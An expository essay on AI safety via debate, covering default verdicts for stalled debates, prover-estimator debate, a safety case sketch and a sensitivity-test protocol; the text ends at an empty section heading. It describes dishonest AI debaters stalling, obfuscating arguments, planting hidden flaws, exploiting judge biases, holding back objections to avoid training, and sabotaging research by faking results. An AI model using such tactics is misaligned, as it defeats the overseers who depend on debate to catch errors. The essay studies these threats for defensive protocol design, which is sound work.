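The verdict can leave open what happened. In the basic version of the model, the doctor loses even though it is still undecided whether she followed the guidelines. Another version makes all the labels fit together by also accepting that she did not follow them. The basic version seems safer for AI debate because, if developers kept the debate's conclusions as facts for later use, the other version would add a claim that nobody had established.

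Long arguments do badly under a burden of persuasion because doubt about any step defeats them. In the murder trial, the prosecution fails if its case against self-defence relies on a witness who may be unreliable. Likewise, an AI debater with this burden would lose an argument of 1,000 steps if the judge were undecided about one of them.

### Four rules for a hundred stalled debates

Suppose that 100 debates have ended in a stalemate. In each one, a proposer defended a claim and an opponent attacked it. Of the 100 claims, 60 are correct, but the judge can't tell which. A win earns a debater 1 point and a loss earns 0. The judge could apply any of four rules:

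| Rule | Result for the 100 claims | Proposer's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | 40 incorrect claims accepted | 1 | 0 |
| Reject the claim | 60 correct claims rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Declare a draw | No verdict on any claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score by the judge's probability | An estimate of 60% for every claim | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last row assumes that the judge knows from experience that 60% of such claims are correct.

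Accepting every claim causes fewer errors than rejecting every claim (40 rather than 60), but it does more harm overall if accepting an incorrect claim is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Rejection is probably the better default for pull requests, because a wrong rejection wastes some work, while a wrong acceptance could break the program for everyone who uses it.

A draw avoids false verdicts but leaves the developers with 100 unanswered questions. It also gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge, as Kovařík and Carey warned. A probability from the judge is more useful to developers, who can act on a 60% estimate when little is at stake and ignore it when a mistake would be serious. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends letting judges express uncertainty so that debate will "fail gracefully" when a question or a debate is confusing.

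None of the four rules rewards honesty in these debates. A proposer gets the same reward for a correct claim as for an incorrect one, because the judge can't tell them apart. The rules differ only in which side they favour, and this affects which debates will stall in future.

If the judge accepts claims by default, the proposer of a false claim earns 0 when the judge can settle the debate and 1 when the judge can't, so the proposer has an incentive to make the argument as long and obscure as possible. If the judge rejects claims by default, the opponent of a true claim has the same incentive to stall, most easily by saying that some step might be wrong. Calling an unsettled debate a draw halves what either dishonest debater can gain by stalling. Scoring by probability gives the proposer of a false claim 0.6 points for a stalemate and the opponent of a true claim 0.4.

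As debaters learn to use these incentives, the share of stalled claims that are correct will change. Suppose the judge accepts every stalled claim, and proposers learn to stall 60 debates about incorrect claims that they would otherwise have lost. The number of stalled debates rises from 100 to 160, and the judge accepts 100 incorrect claims instead of 40.

If the same thing happened under probability scoring, the judge could lower the estimate from 60% to 37.5%, since 60 of the 160 claims are correct. But honest proposers would earn 0.375 points instead of 0.6, although their arguments were as good as before, and dishonest ones would still prefer 0.375 to losing. A default can give every stalled debate a verdict, but it gives the debaters no reason to avoid stalemates.

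### Presuming that one debater is honest

Under the 2019 OpenAI rules, the judge treats an argument as correct by default if neither debater can show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge what to assume when a debate ends early because no challenged objections are left. The judge should assume that each objection a debater conceded would probably have succeeded, and that no obvious objection to any other claim would have succeeded.

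The judge must also presume that one debater is honest, although the wording is "exactly one" in one place in the rules and "at least one" in another. "At least one" is enough for the judge to infer that any claim both debaters agree on is true, and that if one debater lies, the other is honest. "Exactly one" also implies that the other debater is lying. This was true in the OpenAI experiments, where one person always defended a wrong answer, but it would mislead the judge if two copies of a well-trained model both argued honestly.

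Recursive debates need some presumption of this kind. In the debate about counting primes, the judge tests a single number at the end, and that test alone gives almost no evidence of how many primes there are below 2^200. The judge can accept Alice's total only because Bob did not challenge her other counts, though he had every reason to.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objects that the judge has to take claims about huge computations as true until someone proves otherwise, and finds this a strange way for a person to judge. Demski would rather have the judge assess each claim on its merits, without assuming anything about whether the debaters could defend it. But then the judge has to be able to verify the winning answer, which limits debate to questions in NP instead of PSPACE.

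Barnes and colleagues admit that the judge's presumption that one debater is honest may be false, but they argue that only optimal play matters. If a judge who makes this presumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy, and how the judge would treat two liars does not matter.

This reply addresses where training should end, not how it gets there. Both debaters may lie early in training, and Barnes and colleagues worried that the judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding smaller improvements. A debater that goes from ten lies per debate to five might receive no more reward than before.

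A commenter suggested that the presumption could reward small improvements after all, because a debater who lies more often is likely to be the first one caught. Suppose two debaters speak at the same time in each round, one lies in 30% of its statements and the other in 10%, and the first exposed lie ends the debate. If every lie is exposed, the more frequent liar loses about 73% of the debates and the other loses about 19%. In the remaining 8%, both lie in the same round.

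This works only if the judge recognises the lies, and a cheap rebuttal prevents that. The commenter also expected that a debater about to be caught would argue that the point was irrelevant.

The judge's inference from an unchallenged claim also depends on whether the debaters can predict when they would lose. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models hold 60 debates on policy questions. Each debater gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. The average estimate rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last, and in 62% of the debates both sides finished with estimates above 75%. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57%.

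Debaters this confident would challenge almost every objection and rarely concede, so few debates would end in the informative way that the 2019 rules describe. But the experiment used general-purpose models available in early 2025, and a debater that loses points for hopeless challenges might learn to judge its chances better.

Honest debaters can also fail to challenge a false argument. Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had a higher pressure and would squirt farther.

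The honest side was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, so a judge following the default would have treated it as correct. The point about perpetual motion might still have persuaded the judge, but the judge would then have had to compare two whole arguments, and Barnes and colleagues wanted debates to come down to one small claim.

### When silence counts as a concession

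Competitive debaters have a similar rule that an unanswered argument counts as conceded. Prasad and Nguyen included it in their instructions to the models. They told each model to quote the claim it was attacking and answer every major opposing argument, and warned that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded". They also warned that a reply to an early argument would count for less if it came only in the final speech.

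This rule penalises debaters for not replying, but not for replying badly. A debater who can keep producing rebuttals with little effort never has to drop an argument, while an honest debater who needs longer to explain each point may run out of space. The rule can therefore make stalemates more likely, because a debater is always better off giving a plausible reply that settles nothing than giving no reply.

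It also rewards debaters for making more arguments than their opponents can answer. In American policy debate, a format for teams of two, many speakers read at about 300 words per minute. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes a point in the high school version when the side defending the proposition has five minutes to answer two opposing speeches totaling 13 minutes. At that speed, it has 1,500 words to answer 3,900. The character limits in the 2019 rules prevent this.

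Under US federal rules, judges can also limit a flood of arguments by excluding relevant evidence if the danger of confusion, delay or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. *Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggests that a mediator could screen an AI debate in the same way before the judge sees it. The mediator could easily remove repetition, but removing a short, plausible reply would be harder because the mediator would have to know whether it actually answered the argument.

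Policy debate also bans new arguments in the final speeches. The May 2026 post proposes this rule for AI debates because AI critics in one project had learned to save their best objection for the last turn. A commenter who had debated competitively suggested a more precise rule, in which every argument must appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. This would deal with objections that a debater deliberately holds back, but not with rebuttals that take little effort to make, because those always respond to the latest statement.

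Two former debaters in the comments thought that competitive formats show more about how debate can fail than about how to make it work. One said that debaters in the most competitive formats often don't argue about the official topic.

Competitive debate needs a default verdict too, because a round usually can't end in a tie. Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, distinguishes two reasons for favouring one side. Artificial presumption is a rule of the game, like the convention in baseball that a tie goes to the runner. Natural presumption favours whatever already exists, because a change may have unforeseen consequences. Natural presumption would be another reason to reject a pull request when the judge can't tell whether it is safe.

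In the American parliamentary debates that Rutledge describes, judges expect the government side to propose a change, and they rule against that side if it fails to prove its case. Government teams had lost about 60% of rounds at most major tournaments for several years. Rutledge thinks the losses were due partly to this convention and partly to teams having only 15 minutes to prepare.

AI judges may favour one side even without such a convention. Prasad and Nguyen wrote their debate topics so that both sides had something to prove, but their panel of AI judges still gave the opposition 71.7% of the wins. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of cases. The topics had no known right answers, so the opposition may sometimes have deserved to win. Still, developers who choose a default should check that the judge isn't already applying a different one. They could restate a claim as its opposite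 and see whether the same side still wins.

### What a burden should demand

A burden of proof that only decides who loses a stalled debate does not discourage stalemates. Suppose the judge in the 100 stalled debates rejects every claim unless the proposer supplies a certain kind of support. Let h be the share of correct claims for which the proposer can supply that support, and d the corresponding share for incorrect claims. The judge then wrongly rejects 60(1 − h) of the 60 correct claims and wrongly accepts 40d of the 40 incorrect ones.

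If h is 90% and d is 10%, the judge makes 6 errors of the first kind and 4 of the second, for a total of 10. If h and d are both 50%, the total is 50, which is worse than the 40 errors from accepting every claim. Whenever h and d are equal, the judge makes at least 40 errors, so the demand is no better than accepting every claim. The demand has to be something that honest debaters can meet much more often than dishonest ones.

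The same is true of the effort needed to defend a claim. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point and that supplying the support takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 points for an honest proposer and 1.2 for a dishonest one. The honest proposer gains 0.9 by supplying it, while the dishonest one would lose 0.2 and does better to concede. If the effort were 0.1 for both, both would supply the support and the judge would learn nothing. If it were 1.2 for both, neither would, and the judge would reject all 60 correct claims. Making a defence harder for everyone therefore doesn't help.

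In the earlier dispute about a function that might crash on an empty list, the coding debater said a network timeout would stop the program first. If the judge asks for more explanation, both an honest and a dishonest debater can write another sentence. If the judge instead asks for a test that disconnects the network, an honest debater can supply one within a minute. A dishonest debater can't supply one that the program will pass, unless it rigs the test without the judge noticing.

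The reviewing debater should have a burden too, such as naming a sequence of events that makes the function crash, much as a defendant has to produce some evidence of self-defence. This would prevent it from winning by merely suggesting that something might go wrong.

These demands work because the function's behaviour is easy to test. Similar demands would hurt the honest side in the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied. An honest opponent who has to say which step is false will lose to an obfuscated argument, and an honest proposer who has to prove every step may lack the resources to do so.

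For long arguments, the burden of proof therefore has to require something easier than locating the flaw or giving a complete proof. In prover-estimator debate, one debater estimates how likely each step is to be true. The protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in October 2026 accounts for how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the steps.

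## Making the proposer defend uncertain steps: prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the proposer write out every step and have the judge check only the step that Bob disputes. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that does this. They call it doubly-efficient debate because honest debaters do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

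### The price of writing everything down

If a computation takes T steps, honest play takes time proportional to T log T. For a million-step computation, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because Bob can read the whole argument and never has to guess which half contains the flaw.

The judge has to answer only a few questions if people always give the same answer to the same question. If their answers vary, the number depends on how much the computation amplifies small differences. Suppose that shifting the chance of a "yes" by 1 percentage point on every question shifts the chance of the final answer by at most K points. The judge then needs ratings in proportion to K². Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. That figure comes from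 a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer. But the method only saves ratings if K is well below the square root of T.

The bigger drawback is that Alice can no longer wait to see what Bob attacks. In the pull request example, the coding debater would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to explain only the function, the step and the library that the reviewing debater challenges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open whether any protocol can keep honest play efficient when a computation leaves no record that a person could check. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, aims for the same two savings with a single AI instead of two debaters.

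### Alice has to say where Bob is wrong

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, goes back to splitting claims. In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which subclaim to attack, so he lost if he couldn't find the false one. Here Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. Alice, the prover, has to find a probability that is wrong. In the version that the 2026 proofs use, a debate runs as follows:

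1. Alice says whether the claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule fixed in advance says which combinations of true subclaims make the claim true, such as "all of them" or "most of them".
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a probability for each subclaim on its own.
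5. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a provisional verdict on the claim. Alice gains on average if Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction she predicted.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. After d splits, the judge rules directly on the last subclaim. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the dispute.

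Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let a be 1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she says it is about right. The number r is between 0 and 1, so the stakes grow with every split:

| Stage | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|
| Start | r^(d+1) if a random draw, which comes out "true" with probability p, matches her answer; otherwise 0 |
| Each split, with k counting down from d to 1 | r^k × a × (m − p), where m is 1 if the provisional verdict is "true" and 0 if not |
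| Judge's ruling | a × (v − p), where v is 1 if the judge accepts the subclaim and 0 if not |

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total.

### A debate in numbers

In a debate with one split and r = 1/2, the stakes are 1/4 at the start, 1/2 at the split and 1 at the judge's ruling. Alice correctly claims that a function is safe. She offers three separate pieces of evidence, all of which hold, and the rule accepts the claim if at least two do. If Bob says 100% throughout, Alice earns 0.25.

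Suppose Bob says 20% instead. Alice expects only 0.05 at the start, and she says his estimate is too low. If Bob then admits that all the evidence holds, he contradicts himself, and Alice gains 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, for a total of 0.45.

Bob could try to keep his estimates consistent, but then he would have to give an 80% chance that at least two of the three pieces fail. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, this leaves each piece with about a 47% chance of holding. Alice gains nothing at the split, but she can pick any piece, say "too low", and gain 0.53 when the judge finds that it holds. Her total is 0.58, so Bob does best by being honest.

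Now suppose the function is unsafe and Alice defends it with an obfuscated argument. The argument has ten subclaims that must all hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a 0% probability, so Alice earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing at the split either.

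Each subclaim now stands at 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. If she had given the right answer and supported it well, she would have earned 0.25 against an honest Bob, so she lost that reward by lying even though Bob never found the flaw. The burden of proof is now on Alice, and a point that neither side can settle counts against her argument.

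This works only if Alice has no private knowledge of the flaw. If she had planted it herself, she could pick the false subclaim, say "too high" and gain 0.9. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked about this case. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against.

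The 2026 proofs also avoid a problem with Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 rules. Under those rules, Bob's estimate for a subclaim could depend on the answers drawn for earlier subclaims, and the next round started from that conditional estimate. Suppose a claim requires two subclaims to be true, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the first a 50% probability. If it is drawn as true, he must give the second 0% to stay consistent. But the draw was random and gave no evidence about either subclaim, so the second is still true half the time. Alice can pick it, say "too low" and gain 0.5 on average without knowing anything that Bob doesn't. In the 2026 proofs, the next round starts from Bob's overall probability for the second subclaim, which is 50%, so Alice gains nothing on average.

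### How Bob can keep up with Alice

Bob may be unable to tell whether any particular subclaim is true. He only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. This means that no test built from Alice's own strategy gives noticeably different average results on the true answers and on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. The 2026 proof constructs such probabilities step by step:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
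2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that separates Bob's answers from the true ones by more than a chosen margin δ.
3. Shift Bob's probabilities slightly to shrink the difference.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

Suppose Alice can recognise code that someone wrote in a hurry, and only 92% of the subclaims about such code are true. If Bob gives each of them a 99% chance of being true, Alice can gain by picking them and saying "too high". Her corrections bring his estimate down to about 92%. Bob still doesn't know which subclaims are false, but neither does Alice.

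With each correction, Bob's strategy uses Alice's one more time. The number of corrections depends on the number of possible combinations, 2^q, and on δ, but not on how hard the subclaims are, so obfuscation no longer forces Bob to solve an intractable problem. With five subclaims and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 100,000 corrections, up to a constant factor.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's answers with the true ones. The proof shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound also grows quickly in longer debates, where the reward for a right answer is small and δ has to be much smaller still. With five splits, five subclaims per split and r = 1/4, the bound allows more than 10^16 corrections per round if Bob's total error is to stay within 1% of that reward. Training may need far less than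 this upper bound, but "comparable effort" describes how effort grows, so it doesn't show that training would fit within a fixed budget.

### What the theorems guarantee

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't cause a much larger error about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. This must hold for every ε, however Bob's doubts about different subclaims are correlated. ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, the measure Li and colleagues use. If all q subclaims are true, ρ is below 2 when the conclusion requires only a majority of them, and equals q when it requires them all. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

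Completeness here means that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. If each condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions, Alice has a strategy that earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, against any Bob of any size. The average is over the random draws in the debate.

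The proof tracks Bob's error from round to round. Suppose his probability for the conclusion is off by 0.8 and ρ is 2. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 0.4 on some subclaim. Alice moves the debate there, and the stakes double. Each split can shrink the error by at most a factor of ρ, but it raises the stakes by the same factor, so Bob gains nothing from the smaller error. If he stays consistent, the judge eventually contradicts him.

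Soundness means that Alice can't get much reward for wrong answers. For every strategy of hers and every η above zero, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. A circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, can compute Bob's strategy if it can query Alice's at each step. The bound holds even when her arguments are unstable, so she can't use instability to get much reward for wrong answers, though it can lose her reward for correct ones.

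Together, the two results describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays the best response to it. The leader chooses the strategy that does best given that response. In an α-approximate equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α by choosing differently. Alice is the leader because Bob's strategy depends on hers.

By the theorem, if α is below ε/ρ^(d+1) and the conditions for completeness hold on all but a very small share of questions, Alice gives wrong answers to less than a fraction 5ε of the questions in every such equilibrium. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five splits, Alice is wrong on less than 5% of questions, but each debater's payoff has to be within 1/409,600 of the best it could get.

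A Bob who beats one version of Alice may also fail against the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

The guarantee holds only on average. Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on some questions, as long as Alice can't identify which ones. Training then rewards her for being right more often, but the payoff from a single debate doesn't show whether her answer was right.

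### When doubt is a cheap rebuttal

Bob's low probabilities look a lot like a cheap rebuttal. He can say that something in the argument is probably wrong without finding or explaining the error, and this can defeat a sound argument that depends on every step.

Suppose Alice defends a claim that depends on 1,000 steps all being true, and she knows they are. The stakes are again 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%, then says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which puts every step at 99.9%. Alice picks a step, says "too low", and gains 0.001 when the judge accepts the step. That is all she gains for being right, and she would have gained about zero if the same argument had a hidden flaw.

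In the example with three pieces of evidence, the same tactic failed because Bob needed a lot of doubt about each piece. To lower the conclusion to 20%, he had to lower each piece to about 47%, which was so far from the truth that Alice could bet against it. The tactic works only when Bob can spread his doubt so thinly that Alice has little to gain by betting against any single estimate.

In principle, raising the stakes faster would make Bob's lie unprofitable. An argument with 1,000 necessary steps is 1,000-stable, so r = 1/1,000 would be enough. But Alice's guaranteed reward would then be one millionth with a single split and one billionth with two. Developers would need an enormous number of debates to detect such a small difference between right and wrong answers.

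Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement when arguments rest on fuzzy human judgements. Researchers who combine many scientific studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and distrust a conclusion that depends on a single study. This is a good reason to be wary of a fragile argument about economic policy, but not to reject a mathematical proof, where the conclusion depends on every step but each step can be certain.

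Elizabeth Barnes made a similar objection in the comments on the 2025 post. The first version required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which ruled out any proof that needs all its steps. The 2026 condition allows such proofs, but the reward shrinks as they get longer. Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is, and Irving agreed. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. She argued that one could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was recognising the honest ones.

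Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. If each piece is right 90% of the time, a majority of nine is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. But if all nine share one source of error, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. For example, nine tests share a source of error if a programmer wrote them all from the same mistaken specification. The protocol doesn't check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means, and safety depends on them getting it right.

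Independent evidence may also be hard to find. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what nine independent pieces of evidence for that would look like.

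### What a safety case would still have to show

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind when they wrote their 2025 safety case sketch, an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. Their system does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The case rests on four claims:

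1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. So few errors can't add up to unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate supports claim 2 by stopping obfuscated arguments from winning. It also supports part of claim 1, since the proofs show that good players of limited size exist, though not that ordinary training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator, but the estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate.

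A system might also avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it could hold back a good objection to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call evidence against this an exploration guarantee and say that nobody yet knows how to get one. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't gaining much from flaws that Bob hadn't exposed.

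The average-case guarantee makes claim 4 harder to support. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. The average run has one bad action, but the average would be the same if one run in 100 had 100 bad actions, enough for sabotage, and the rest had none. So besides the error rate, the sketch relies on frequent resets, further training and repeated debates about the final paper.

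Claim 2 also needs a judge without serious systematic errors. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, imagined a judge who always finds claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob would then have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said such a bias could spoil even a debate that explored every branch.

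Alice might also use a term in different senses in different subclaims, as the dishonest debaters did with an iceberg's "displacement". Cross-examination would help expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank because they did not yet know how to support it. They don't think safety strictly depends on stability, since an unstable question should get no answer. But if most questions in AI research turn out to be unstable, the protocol would be safe but developers would rarely get an answer from it.

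## Rejecting arguments that depend on every step: the sensitivity test

Prover-estimator debate gives Alice very little reward for a correct argument that depends on every step, but you can't tell from the score of one debate that this was the reason. The protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in October 2026 tests for this dependence explicitly. Before anyone asks whether Alice's subclaims are true, Bob calculates how easily a few errors among them could overturn her conclusion, and she loses immediately if the answer is too easily.

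### How the debate runs

The debaters and the judge first agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true". They also fix the number of splits, d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. She loses if her answers, combined under the rule, contradict her answer to the claim.
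3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the new claim, Alice has to stand by her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

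In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

Alice can only split claims and commit to answers. She can't answer an attack with another plausible sentence, so she has little room for low-effort rebuttals. People could still argue about the rule, such as whether a majority of papers is enough. The protocol therefore needs a rule that people can easily verify, and that rule may reject a split whose relevance is hard to check.

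### Seventeen wrong papers or one

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, and concludes that a majority do. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is false only if the true number is 49 or lower. In that case, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66 papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of being one of them.

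If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority. Bob might then find it only 2% of the time by picking a paper at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure that none was wrong.

For a majority vote, the sensitivity is the number of papers Alice counts in favour divided by the number that must be wrong to overturn the result:

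| Papers in favour, out of 99 | Errors that overturn the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

With a limit of 4, the first three arguments pass and the other two fail.

When a conclusion requires every subclaim to be true (a logical AND), a single error always overturns a positive conclusion. The sensitivity then equals the number of subclaims, so an argument with 99 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 99. But if Alice says the conclusion is false because one particular step is false, the sensitivity is only 1, and Bob pursues that step. The claim that a program has a bug is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it has none.

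### Fractional block sensitivity

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers, and no others, would change her conclusion. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, s, is the largest possible total weight:

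s = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are also sums. Its solution is a set of weights that describes the best way to hide errors. If a liar picks a block at random in proportion to these weights and puts false answers there, the conclusion is always wrong, but each subclaim has at most a 1/s chance of being false.

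Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more. The weights inside every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the aim is to make the total as small as possible:

s = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

The two programs always have the same optimal value. Bob uses the dual weights to choose where to look, picking subclaim i with probability t_i/s. Any set of errors that overturns the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of the errors with probability at least 1/s. No other way of picking guarantees him a better chance. In the example with 66 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero.

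The weights are unequal when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a function is safe if its input check works and at least two of three further tests give the right result, and Alice says all four subclaims are true. The conclusion fails if the input check is broken or if two tests are wrong. The dual gives the input check a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore picks the input check 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the function is unsafe, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked all four equally often, he would find a broken input check only 25% of the time.

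The calculation can require a lot of computing. Four subclaims have only 15 possible blocks, but 99 have more than 10^29. Majority votes have a simple formula because all the papers in favour play the same role. A less regular rule would be practical only with few subclaims.

### A short objection that the judge can check

It takes Bob very little work to object that an argument is too sensitive. If Alice relies on 50 of 99 papers, he can name any five of them and point out that each would overturn the majority if it were wrong. Each of these five blocks has a weight of 1, so their total weight is 5, above the limit of 4. The judge can confirm this by counting, without reading any of the papers.

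A false objection is just as easy to refute. If Bob says that the argument from 66 papers is too sensitive, Alice gives each paper a weight of 1/17. The judge can see that the total is below 4 and that overturning the majority takes at least 17 errors.

The usual reply to a long argument is that there must be a flaw somewhere. That takes as little effort as the sensitivity objection but gives the judge nothing to check. The sensitivity objection ends the debate by settling whether the argument is admissible. The claim may still be true, since exactly 50 papers may really support the assumption. Alice has the burden of proof, but she needs only one less sensitive way to support the claim.

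### Why repeated debates expose a false claim

If the original claim is wrong, Bob wins with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. The proof follows the error down the tree:

1. Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her answers to the subclaims imply it. At least one of those answers must therefore be wrong too.
2. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block.
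3. The dual weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies.
5. After d splits, the error has survived with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, and the judge's answer contradicts Alice's. If she broke a rule earlier, she has already lost.

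With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three splits, Bob exposes a false claim in at least 1 of every 64 debates on average. After about 190 debates, the chance that he has exposed it at least once is 95%. The judge answers at most 190 questions across those debates. If each split has 99 parts, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 questions. An honest Alice would need to answer only 297 subclaims per debate, since she splits only the claims that Bob picks.

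If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice who has a robust argument and can answer every subclaim wins every time the debate is repeated, so developers can reject a claim after a single loss. But if the judge wrongly contradicts her in 1% of debates, independently each time, she has only about a 15% chance of winning all 190. Developers would then have to compare how often debaters lose, which takes more debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate and of single-AI protocols assume an error-free judge, because they treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The paper instead includes the chance that a person carries out a check incorrectly.

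Repetition also matters when Alice is right but has no robust argument. Suppose that exactly 50 papers support the assumption. If she says so, she loses immediately. If she says that 66 do, 16 of her answers are false, but in a debate with three splits she might lose only 1 time in 66. Exaggerating therefore gives her better odds in a single debate. Over 190 debates, Bob would have about a 94% chance of exposing her at least once, but she would still get no reward for being honest. Developers could fix this by giving her a small reward for declining to answer.

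### What the worst-case guarantee adds

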